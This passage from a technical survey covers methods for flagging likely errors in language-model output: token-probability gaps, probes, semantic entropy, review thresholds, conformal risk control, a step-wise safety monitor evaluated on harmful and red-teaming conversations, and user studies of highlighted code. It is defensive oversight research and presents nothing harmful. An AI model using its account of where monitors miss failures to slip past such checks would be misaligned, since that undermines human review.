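A model that edits a text can make an error by leaving a wrong word unchanged. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, studied this in automatic post-editing, where a model receives a sentence with its machine translation and corrects the translation. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, on English literature that Google Translate had translated into Sinhala. They sorted the 20,784 tokens it produced in a test by comparing each with the machine translation and a professional's corrected version.

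| What the model did | Share of tokens | Mean probability | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct copy (kept a token the professional kept) | 64.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Missed edit (kept a token the professional changed) | 29.0% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Unnecessary edit (changed a token the professional kept) | 5.2% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correct edit (made the professional's change) | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.84 |

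The model's confidence depended on whether it had made an edit, and hardly on whether that decision was correct. A monitor that flags low probabilities would mostly flag the model's edits, but 85% of the mistakes were missed edits. Of the missed edits, 84.8% had a probability above 0.9, as did 59.4% of the unnecessary edits, so flagging probabilities below 0.9 would catch only about 19% of all mistakes.

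Wijesiri and colleagues didn't measure the top-two gap, but the probabilities limit its possible values. If the model always chose its most probable token, the average gap was between 0.90 and 0.95 for both kinds of copy and between 0.60 and 0.81 for edits. The range for edits is wide enough that the gap could still separate good edits from bad ones better than probability did.

Many of the counted mistakes may be harmless, because the test compares each token with one professional's version. In a sample of 200 corrections from this collection, 49.5% were purely stylistic. But this probably doesn't explain why the first two rows match. If half of the missed edits were harmless and had the same average probability as correct copies, 0.95, the other half would also have to average about 0.95 for the rows to match.

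The separation was better on other texts. With a much worse machine translation, where professionals mostly fixed real errors, missed edits had an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for correct copies. Unnecessary edits averaged 0.77, compared with 0.84 for correct edits. The literature results therefore look like a bad case, but even with the worse translation, many unnecessary edits had a probability above 0.9.

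A second experiment penalised the model for departing from the machine translation. A fixed penalty improved the output more than penalties based on the model's probabilities or entropy. Wijesiri and colleagues take this as further evidence that confidence was uninformative, but the entropy result is weak support. The entropy-based penalty is scaled by entropy as a fraction of its maximum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the average entropy of an unnecessary edit, 0.91, is only 8% of the maximum, so the penalty may have been too small to matter.

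### Errors that are already in the text

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests what happens when a model has to continue from someone else's mistake. The dataset has 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and 900 corrupted versions, in which a wrong number replaces the result of one step. The wrong number might be one too high or ten times too large, and later steps in the text follow from it. The model then works out the rest of the problem.

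To detect the corruption, the researchers compared six output signals, including the average top-two gap, with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers in one of the model's hidden layers. They also tested whether each signal predicted failure, meaning a wrong final answer to a problem that the model solved in its uncorrupted version. The appendix reports the gap separately for three of the five setups. All figures in the table are AUROCs.

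| Model | Best output signal, corruption | Top-two gap, corruption | Probe, corruption | Top-two gap, failure | Probe, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.574 | 0.451 | 0.985 | 0.585 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.432 | 0.997 | 0.621 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.587 | not reported | 0.994 | not reported | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.637 | not reported | 0.993 | not reported | 0.47 |
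| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 0.694 | 0.646 | 0.989 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

A gap monitor would have missed most of these corruptions. For the two Llama models, the gap was even slightly larger on average when the text contained a mistake. The probe identified nearly every corrupted problem but didn't predict which of them would end in a new wrong answer.

That second result occurred because the researchers trained the probe to recognise corruption. It gave nearly all corrupted problems a high score, so the scores were of little use for ranking them. A probe trained to predict failure might do better.

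For both Llama models, the gap predicted failure slightly better than the probe did, but chance could explain this. The models were small and solved only 23% to 31% of the uncorrupted problems, or 12.8% with reasoning switched on, which left few right answers that corruption could turn wrong. The paper doesn't give the number of failures. With 15 failures among 258 problems, for instance, a useless signal could easily score between 0.35 and 0.65. By the paper's formula, the comparison group also includes problems that the model got wrong without corruption, so the test doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

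The probe may detect corruption partly through surface features, such as unusually large numbers, rather than by checking the arithmetic. In one test, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 using only the average of the input tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the network's first layer. The model hasn't calculated anything at that stage, so the probe must have used surface features. But surface features are less likely to explain why probes trained only on other kinds of mistake also detected results that were one too high, with an AUROC of at least 0.916.

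### Asking the model to check its answer

An operator can also ask the model whether its answer is right and measure the probability of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Xie and colleagues use

$$c = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If these two tokens hold all the probability, the signed gap between them is $2c - 1$, so it ranks answers in the same order as $c$. The method amounts to a gap monitor for a question about correctness, which avoids the problem of alternative wordings. It requires generating one extra token and processing the question and answer again. On TriviaQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.748 to 0.859 across five open-weight models.

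Asking a model to judge its own answers can catch errors that the original token probabilities miss. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 TriviaQA questions, of which it answered 75.5% correctly, and then had it judge each answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Flagging the answers it rejected would send about 9% of all answers to a reviewer, and more than four in five of those would be wrong. Among the wrong answers, the average logprob predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.481).

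Models may be too lenient when they judge themselves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruct models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user.

### Probes on hidden layers

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's hidden state just after the answer, before the request to check it. The probe predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of the other measures. That verdict was the model's own "yes" or "no" and was often wrong, so these figures don't measure how well either method detects wrong answers. For predicting whether the answer was correct, the average logprob scored 0.76 and stated confidence 0.74, but they report no figure for the probe in the main experiment.

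In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answers were correct, using six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They converted each layer's hidden state into token probabilities, as if the network ended there, and gave the classifiers measures such as the entropy at each layer. These classifiers had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Classifiers that used the hidden states directly scored lower for most models.

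Much of that success may come from information an output monitor already has, since the last layer's entropy was among the most useful measures. Liu and colleagues report that classifiers using only the earlier layers beat those using only the last one for every model, so the earlier layers did add useful information. But the researchers compared their classifiers mainly with stated confidence and didn't test the top-two gap.

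It is also unclear how much probes help with confident errors. Huang and colleagues examined Mistral-7B's answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 and found that right and wrong answers developed similarly across layers. In both, the model settled on its token only in the last 15% of the layers. Liu and colleagues pooled answers at all levels of confidence, so their results could come mostly from errors that token probabilities would also reveal. An operator could check whether a probe catches confident errors by testing it only on answers with large gaps.

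Probes take little computation while the model runs, but they require access to the hidden layers, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. They also need labeled answers for training, and Liu and colleagues used about 5,200 on TriviaQA.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

As Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on SimpleQA suggested, a wrong answer with large gaps may still change on the next attempt. Semantic entropy measures this kind of disagreement. The software samples $N$ answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

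$$SE = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of answers in group $k$. If seven of ten answers agree and the other three share a different meaning, the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten agree, it is 0, even if they are all wrong.

Such agreement on a wrong answer is common. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from four commercial and open-weight models on seven tasks. All samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions with a hallucinated answer, depending on the task. The share was lowest on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and highest on summaries of financial texts. Huang and colleagues found that 68.4% of the instruct models' confident errors recurred when they sampled ten more answers.

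Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruct models. The second figure seems unusually low. Gabriel and Wang's related measure, agreement with the greedy answer, averaged 0.793 for models of similar size on the same two question sets. Differences in sampling or grouping may explain the discrepancy.

### Combining token and meaning signals

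Token probabilities can signal a possible error even when all the samples agree. Pawar and colleagues give the example of a model that reads amounts from handwritten cheques. The software that compares the readings rates two that differ by one digit as nearly the same in meaning, but the gap between the top two tokens' log probabilities at that digit may be small.

They tested several ways to combine the two kinds of signal:

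- TopK averages entropy over the samples and adds the variance of their average logprobs.
- CoCoA multiplies one answer's uncertainty by how much its meaning differs from the samples.
- The "stacked" detector is a classifier trained on many token and meaning signals, including the log gap.

The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. "Graded similarity" measures how far the samples differ in meaning without sorting them into groups.

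| Task | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
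| Questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

Semantic entropy was the weakest or joint weakest method in every row, but no method was best in all of them. Across all four models, some version of the stacked detector led or tied in 11 of 26 comparisons. Each task had only 30 to 200 examples, and on every task the leading method's confidence interval overlapped at least one competitor's.

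GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, so these figures don't include the top-two gap. Other tests suggest that lower-ranked candidates can help. On the finance and law questions, going from one candidate per token to three raised the stacked detector's AUROC from 0.634 to 0.741 and TopK's from 0.621 to 0.721. On SQuAD, the stacked detector's AUROC hardly changed (0.767 and 0.768).

All of these methods need about ten answers per question, roughly ten times as much generation as a gap monitor, and software to compare the answers' meanings. The stacked detector also needs marked answers from the same task. An operator could save money by sampling only when the gap is small, but this would miss the confident errors that sampling is supposed to catch.

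Some errors escape both kinds of signal. Of the questions where the model hallucinated and its samples all agreed, 21% to 56%, depending on the task, had lower TopK uncertainty than the typical correct answer. Catching these errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a source document to compare with the answer, or random checks of unflagged output.

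## Choosing a threshold for review

The best threshold for a monitor depends on the model, the task, the reviewers' time and the cost of a missed error.

### Why a fixed number doesn't carry over

A fixed threshold such as 0.1 flags different tokens at different temperatures if the monitor uses the probabilities after temperature is applied. The right threshold also depends on the task. Translation produces many harmless near-ties with gaps below 0.1, while the gap trigger for code worked with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.8. Post-training also pushes gaps towards 1, so a threshold that suits a base model may flag almost nothing in its instruct version.

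The best threshold for related signals also varies by model. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) found that the best threshold on an entropy-based score was 32 for three small models, 39 for a larger one and between 10 and 30 for models that write at length. The threshold also depends on the number of possible answers. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) used an entropy threshold of 1.3 nats for questions with ten options. With four options, entropy can't exceed 1.39 nats, so the same threshold would flag almost nothing. The paper rescaled it to 0.78 nats, the same fraction of the maximum.

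### Risk and coverage

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that describe any threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers without help, and selective risk is the error rate of those answers. For a review monitor, coverage is the share of answers that go out unflagged, or one minus the review rate. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

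The invented table below gives points on such a curve for the earlier example, in which 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong.

| Flag mean gaps below | Flagged | Errors caught | Precision | Coverage | Error rate of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 10.0% |
| 0.60 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 95% | 7.9% |
| 0.75 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 82 | 21% | 60% | 3.0% |
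| 0.92 | 600 | 93 | 16% | 40% | 1.8% |

Each step down the table adds a batch of answers with a lower error rate than the one before. Half of the first 50 flagged answers are wrong, compared with 23% of the next 150 and 11% of the 200 after that. If the gap had no relation to errors, about 10% of the answers in every batch would be wrong.

The curve also changes when errors become rarer. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the threshold is still 0.75. If the monitor still flags 60% of wrong answers and 140 of every 900 correct ones, it flags 12 wrong answers and about 152 of the 980 correct ones. Precision is then about 7%, so a reviewer would check about 14 flagged answers to find one error.

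### Tuning a constant on labelled answers

The most direct method is to collect answers that people have marked right or wrong, draw the curve and pick a threshold that meets a target. Based on the table, an operator who wants at most 5% of unflagged answers to be wrong would choose a threshold of 0.75. The operator should then check the choice on other labelled answers, because a threshold usually looks slightly better on the data used to choose it.

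Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested how well such a threshold transfers between languages. They used 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of a set of options. They applied the threshold to the probability of the top option rather than to the gap. For each model, they found the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers were 95% accurate in English. On average, 85% of answers met the threshold.

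With the same thresholds, accuracy among accepted answers to translated versions of the questions averaged 92.6% over 13 other languages and was 90.0% in Tamil. The error rate among accepted Tamil answers therefore doubled, from 5% to 10%, even though a smaller share of answers (80%) met the threshold. Across languages, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy.

Setting a new threshold for each language brought accuracy most of the way back to 95%. Accuracy on other items was 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language, 94.7% with 200, and 94.9% with 500. But this reduced average coverage to 73%, and to 60% in Tamil. A monitor built this way would send 40% of Tamil answers to a reviewer, compared with 15% of English ones.

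Other tests had mixed results on whether thresholds and calibration transfer to new settings. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a decision model for European languages, found that calibration varied more by task than by language, so a new task needs its own calibration more than a new language does. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a limit on errors set in English held only for languages where accuracy fell by less than about one percentage point. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that thresholds tuned on one collection of long factual texts kept the error rate roughly at its target on another. An operator can't know in advance whether a threshold will transfer, so even a small labelled sample from the new setting is valuable.

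### Filling a review budget

An operator without labelled answers can set a threshold from the reviewers' capacity. If reviewers can check 200 of every 1,000 answers, the monitor flags the 200 with the smallest gaps, which puts the threshold at the 20th percentile of recent gaps. DeepConf also used a percentile limit, but to choose which attempts to abandon.

The tianpan.co blog post *Abstain or Escalate* recommends working out the reviewers' capacity first and setting the threshold to fit it. In its example, a system that produces 100,000 answers a day and flags 15% of them sends 15,000 to reviewers. At three minutes each, the reviews take 750 hours a day, enough work for about 94 people working eight hours each.

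A percentile threshold fixes the number of answers to review but not the number of errors that get through. If a model's error rate doubles, the threshold still flags the same number of answers, so it will usually miss more errors. Salem and colleagues tested a fixed cut-off on multiple-choice science questions, again using the probability of the top option. It accepted about 90% of the answers from each of three models, but the error rates among those answers were 8.7%, 13.6% and 18.8%. (The paper describes the cut-off as the median score, which should have accepted only half.)

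*Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-based Entity Linking in Tabular Data* (Bono, Belotti and Palmonari, 2025) measures how much a review budget can improve a dataset. Entity linking matches a name in a table to an entry in a database, here Wikidata. In one example, the name "Hyde" appears in the county column of a table of South Dakota high schools. The model has to choose Hyde County, South Dakota, from a list that also includes Hyde County, North Carolina, and *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*.

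One way to find doubtful links is to run the model ten times and see whether its answer changes, but this is expensive. Bono and colleagues trained a small program to predict that variation from a single run:

1. In a warm-up phase, run the model ten times on each prompt at a temperature of 1 and compute the entropy of the ten answers.
2. For each run, record the top probability and the entropy at each of the first ten generated tokens.
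3. Train a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict the entropy of the ten answers from those token values.
4. For each new prompt, run the model once and use the prediction to decide whether a person should check the link.

The program can be trained without correct answers because it learns to predict how much the model's answers vary. With a dataset of 2,000 names, it needed 10% to 20% of the data to reach stable performance. Adding measurements from the model's hidden layers made almost no difference once the program had the values from the generated tokens.

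Bono and colleagues then ranked the links by predicted uncertainty and assumed that a person corrected the top of the list without mistakes. For all five models, this raised accuracy far more than correcting links at random, especially when few links were corrected. The single-run prediction did nearly as well as the entropy of ten real runs and better than perplexity. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, correcting the 200 flagged ones raises accuracy from 90% to 96%, while correcting 200 at random raises it to 92%.

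No uncertainty threshold can find an error that the model repeats every time. The table shows how often this happened in ten runs.

| Model | Right every time | Answer varied | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TableLlama | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18% | 76% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 84% | 1% |

For Gemma-2-9B, a reviewer who corrected every link that varied would check 23% of the links and still leave 10% wrong. In one such error, a model linked the name of the Bilen language to the Bilen people in all ten runs, and the program correctly predicted that the answer would hardly vary.

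The warm-up temperature also matters. At a low temperature the answers rarely change, which leaves little variation to learn from, and at a high temperature much of the variation is noise. The study used top probability and entropy, so it doesn't show how well the top-two gap would work, though the gap would be easy to record too.

### Comparing the cost of a review with the cost of an error

A budget shows how many answers people can check but not how many are worth checking. Suppose a review costs $2 and always finds the error, and a missed error costs $40. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, leaving it unchecked costs $40p$ on average. A review is worthwhile when

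$$40p > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{2}{40} = 5\%$$

If reviewers found only 70% of the errors in the answers they checked, the limit would rise to 0.05/0.70, or about 7%. Rejecting an answer when its chance of error is too high is an old idea. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, traces it to Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition.

The rule requires a probability of error, which the gap doesn't provide. An operator can estimate one by sorting labelled answers into bands by gap and calculating the share that are wrong in each band. In the invented table, 11 of the 200 answers with gaps between 0.85 and 0.92 are wrong (5.5%), so answers in that band are only just worth reviewing. Of the 400 answers with larger gaps, 7 are wrong (1.8%), so those aren't worth reviewing.

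With no review, the 100 errors cost $4,000. With a threshold of 0.75, 200 reviews cost $400 and the 40 missed errors cost $1,600, for a total of $2,000. Reviewing all 1,000 answers also costs $2,000, so the monitor saves nothing at this threshold. Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.92 reduce the total to $1,520 and $1,480. The difference between these two is small, and only 11 errors in the sample have gaps between 0.85 and 0.92, which is too few to tell reliably which threshold is better.

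A monitor with low precision can still save money. In the version with only 20 errors, about 7% of flagged answers are wrong, which is above the 5% limit. The 164 reviews cost about $330 and the eight missed errors cost $320, for a total of $650, compared with $800 for no review and $2,000 for checking everything.

### Conformal risk control

A threshold tuned on a small sample may do worse on new answers simply by chance. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to a monitor that raises an alarm when a score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To limit false alarms to a share $\epsilon$ of correct answers, they choose the largest threshold that satisfies

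$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of correct answers in the calibration data and $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of them that the monitor flags. The formula adds one imaginary correct answer to the sample and counts it as a false alarm. With 500 correct answers and a limit of 10%, the threshold may flag 49 of them instead of 50.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration samples an operator might draw, so an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that flags more than 10% of correct answers. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen share of samples, such as 5%. With an exact binomial bound, the threshold could flag only about 38 of the 500.

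An operator can limit missed errors in the same way, by choosing the smallest threshold that meets the condition on wrong answers. With 100 wrong answers and a limit of 20%, the monitor may miss at most 19. In the invented table, the smallest threshold that qualifies is 0.85, where the monitor misses 18. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 wrong answers in the calibration data, even if the monitor catches them all. If a model gets one answer in 50 wrong, an operator would need to label about 950 answers to find that many.

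*NL2RCtrl* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the guarantee. The calibration answers and the new answer must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. This assumption fails if users start asking harder questions. The quantity to be limited must also have a maximum and must never increase as the rule becomes more cautious. The share of errors that the monitor misses meets this condition because flagging more answers can't increase it, but the error rate among unflagged answers can rise. If 40 of 800 unflagged answers are wrong and the monitor flags one more correct answer, the rate rises from 40/800 to 40/799. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares methods for limiting quantities that can increase in this way.

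The guarantee holds even if the gap has no relation to errors, but the monitor would then have to flag at least about 80% of all answers to keep missed errors below 20%. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) points out that conformal risk control supplies the calibration step but not the score.

### The CRC Monitor

Schirmer and colleagues call their monitor CRC, for conformal risk control. After each step of an answer, a separate model, the verifier, scores the text so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. An alarm can end the answer or send it to a stronger verifier or a person to check.

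They compared this with e-valuator, a method that uses the whole series of scores. It trains a classifier for each step to estimate whether the scores so far look more like those of a failed or a successful answer, and raises an alarm when the evidence for failure is strong enough. The comparison covered mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and two collections of harmful or potentially harmful exchanges. The figures below, for a false-alarm limit of 20%, come from *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of results that the paper shows in charts. The last two columns show how much of the text the model had produced, on average, when a correct alarm came.

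| Test | Failures caught, CRC | Failures caught, e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MATH | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

In three of the four tests, the single threshold caught about as many failures as the more complex method and raised alarms at least as early. It caught far fewer on the Red Teaming conversations, so the history of scores can still be useful. The verifier for those conversations was a general safety classifier, while the FineHarm verifier was trained on that dataset.

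A false-alarm limit of 20% can still produce many unnecessary reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems, so 1,000 answers would include about 100 wrong ones. The monitor would catch 75 of these and could also flag up to 180 correct answers. If it flagged all 180, its precision would be about 29%.

In the test most relevant to a gap monitor, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral-7B's own token probabilities, scoring each step of its solutions by the least likely token. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this method caught around half of the wrong solutions, while the verifier caught more than 90%. Self-certainty, which uses all the candidates at each position, did no better than the token probabilities. The test didn't include the top-two gap, but it showed that a careful threshold couldn't make up for a weak signal.

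The monitor uses one threshold for every step, so long answers have more chances to set off an alarm. The calibration keeps the overall share of false alarms within the limit, but the monitor may flag long correct answers more often than short correct ones.

### Limits that a better threshold can't remove

Kotte tested risk control using the log gap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with open-weight models on eight datasets. The gap's average AUROC was 0.82 for extracting records in a fixed format, but only 0.58 and 0.62 for two sets of factual questions, and between 0.49 and 0.54 for multiple choice and labelling names in text. Agreement between repeated answers did better than the gap on seven of the eight datasets.

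Some targets require many flags whatever the signal. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable error rate among unflagged answers. Even if every flagged answer is wrong, the monitor has to flag at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all answers. In the running example, getting from a 10% error rate to 5% requires flagging at least 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%. A perfect signal would therefore need 53 flags for what the gap achieves with 200. On one of Kotte's sets of factual questions, the models got 80% of the answers wrong on average. Reducing that to 10% would require flagging at least 78% of answers, so an operator should look for a better model before tuning a threshold.

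A guarantee also stops applying when the questions change. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, with a 10% limit on the error rate of accepted answers. They then tested the thresholds on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B.

They had defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, which could have exaggerated the problem. When they defined difficulty by another model's score instead, the limit still failed in 31% to 39% of trials for the three models.

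Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions nearly eliminated the failures for Qwen and Llama. The version with the strongest guarantee, which covers all groups at once, reduced Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48% on an unchanged mix of questions.

Even without a change in the questions, the ordinary method exceeded its limit in 9% to 11% of trials, although the guarantee allowed only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but a valid guarantee should already account for the size of that set. Other likely causes are random variation in the test set, which was equally small, and choosing among 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for the number tried.

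Larger changes are harder to handle. When Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. At least 40% of the answers on every new dataset were wrong, so the monitor would have had to flag at least a third of the answers to meet the limit.

### After a model update

A new version of a model can change both the size of the gaps and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. A percentile threshold keeps the number of reviews stable after an update, which can hide these changes. If nearly all gaps are now above 0.999, the monitor will still flag the lowest 20%, even if those outputs are now barely more likely to be wrong than the rest.

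An operator can test whether a threshold still works after a model update by running a fixed set of labelled questions on each new version. The new answers need new labels, since an update can turn right answers into wrong ones, but comparing the gaps between versions needs no labels and gives an early warning. Du and colleagues' results suggest that about 200 labelled items may be enough to choose a usable threshold. Setting a limit on missed errors requires more items, because it depends on the number of wrong answers in the sample.

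Until a new threshold is ready, it is safest to send the answers to a person. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) applies this rule to each type of question separately. If a question's type has no fitted threshold, the software does not accept the model's answer.

Some methods adjust the threshold continuously as people mark new answers. In Kotte's tests with gradual changes, fixed thresholds broke their limit in 15 of 25 cases, while an adaptive threshold did so in only 1. The printed formula lowers the threshold after too many errors, which would let more answers through when it should let fewer through. This may be a misprint, so an operator should check the direction before using the formula.

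### Random checks of unflagged answers

If reviewers see only flagged answers, they can measure precision but not how many errors the monitor misses. In the running example, they would find 60 errors among the 200 flagged answers whether the other 800 contained no errors or 400. To estimate how many errors the monitor misses, reviewers also need to check some unflagged answers, which the operator has to choose at random for the result to apply to the rest.

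Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the 800 unflagged answers and finds five errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, which suggests 40 missed errors and a recall of 60%. But with a sample of only 100, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which corresponds to 13 to 90 missed errors and a recall between 40% and 82%. If checks over several weeks find 20 errors in 400 unflagged answers, the interval narrows to between 3% and 8%.

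Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that there are none. Salem and colleagues use the rule of three, under which the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ when $n$ trials produce zero cases. After 300 random checks without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. In the version of the example with only 20 errors, eight remain among the 836 unflagged answers. A random sample of 100 of those answers would miss all eight more than a third of the time.

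Random checks of unflagged answers also supply data for choosing the next threshold. Flagged answers all have small gaps, so their labels alone can't show whether the threshold should be higher. The operator can combine both sets of labels by weighting each randomly checked answer by the number of unflagged answers it represents. If reviewers check 100 of 800 unflagged answers, each checked answer counts eight times.

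## Showing flags to people, and what people do with them

After a monitor flags text, a person still has to find the error, if there is one. Researchers have tested highlights based on model confidence with programmers, transcript editors, translators and people looking up medical facts. The highlights rarely made these people reliably faster or more accurate, even when the signal behind them ranked errors fairly well. None of the experiments displayed the top-two gap, so the evidence comes from token probability and related signals.

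### Forms a flag can take

| Form | What the person sees | What the person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured or underlined words | The whole text, with doubtful words marked | Whether each marked word is wrong, and how closely to read the rest |
| Adjustable threshold | The same text, with a slider that adds or removes marks | How many marks are worth checking |
| Alternatives on hover | Other candidates for a marked word | Which candidate is right, if any |
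| One score per answer | A number or bar next to the answer | Whether to accept, check or discard the whole answer |
| Review queue | Flagged answers, one after another | Whether to approve, correct or reject each one |
| Request for help | A paused system and its current situation | What the system should do next |

A flag can also be audible, such as slower playback. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), participants listened for speech recognition errors. Slowing only the low-confidence results took 7% more time than normal playback and 11% less time than slowing everything.

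A slider lets the reviewer change a setting that the operator may have chosen carefully. If a reviewer uses it to remove half the marks because the page looks cluttered, the operator's estimate of how many errors the monitor catches no longer applies, so the software should record the setting the reviewer used.

In a review queue, the main danger is alert fatigue, where people respond less to warnings after many false ones. In the running example of 1,000 answers, the monitor flags 200, of which 140 are correct. A reviewer who approves seven out of ten items may start approving items without checking them. If the reviewer misses half of the 60 errors in the queue, accuracy rises from 90% to 93% instead of 96%.

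### Programmers and highlighted code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlights with 30 employees of a large US technology company who had experience with Python. Each participant received three short exercises with flawed solutions from Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. They had ten minutes to correct each solution and could run automatic tests at any time.

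Each person did one exercise without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that had a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights from an "edit model". To build the edit model, the researchers asked six other programmers per exercise to correct the same solutions. It highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

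| Average result | No highlights | Low token probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rating of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The probability highlights were not significantly better than no highlights on any of these measures. With the edit model, participants finished about a minute sooner than with the probability highlights (p = 0.003) and about 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, though the latter difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). The time limit may have hidden a larger effect, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with the edit model. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

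The probability highlights often fell on correct code at points where several continuations were possible, such as the start of a function, a comparison or a new variable name. In one exercise they missed a function with the wrong name and a keyword that doesn't exist in Python.

Judging by the participants' edits, the probability highlights did little to help them locate problems. Without highlights, participants changed 23% of the tokens that the probability threshold would have marked, barely more than the 21% they changed among all tokens. They changed 47% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked. Showing the edit model's highlights raised that figure to 65%, while showing the probability highlights raised the 23% only to 26%.

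The edit model was a best case, since it used corrections to the same code that participants saw. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code from records of its users' earlier edits. Those records include style changes and omit errors that nobody noticed, so a model trained on them would leave similar errors unmarked.

A gap monitor could mark different tokens from the ones highlighted in this experiment. If a token with a probability of 0.69 was the model's first choice, its gap was at least 0.38, so the highlights weren't limited to near-ties. But a new variable name can easily produce a near-tie without being an error, so lowering the threshold probably wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

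### Uncertainty about words, steps and whole answers

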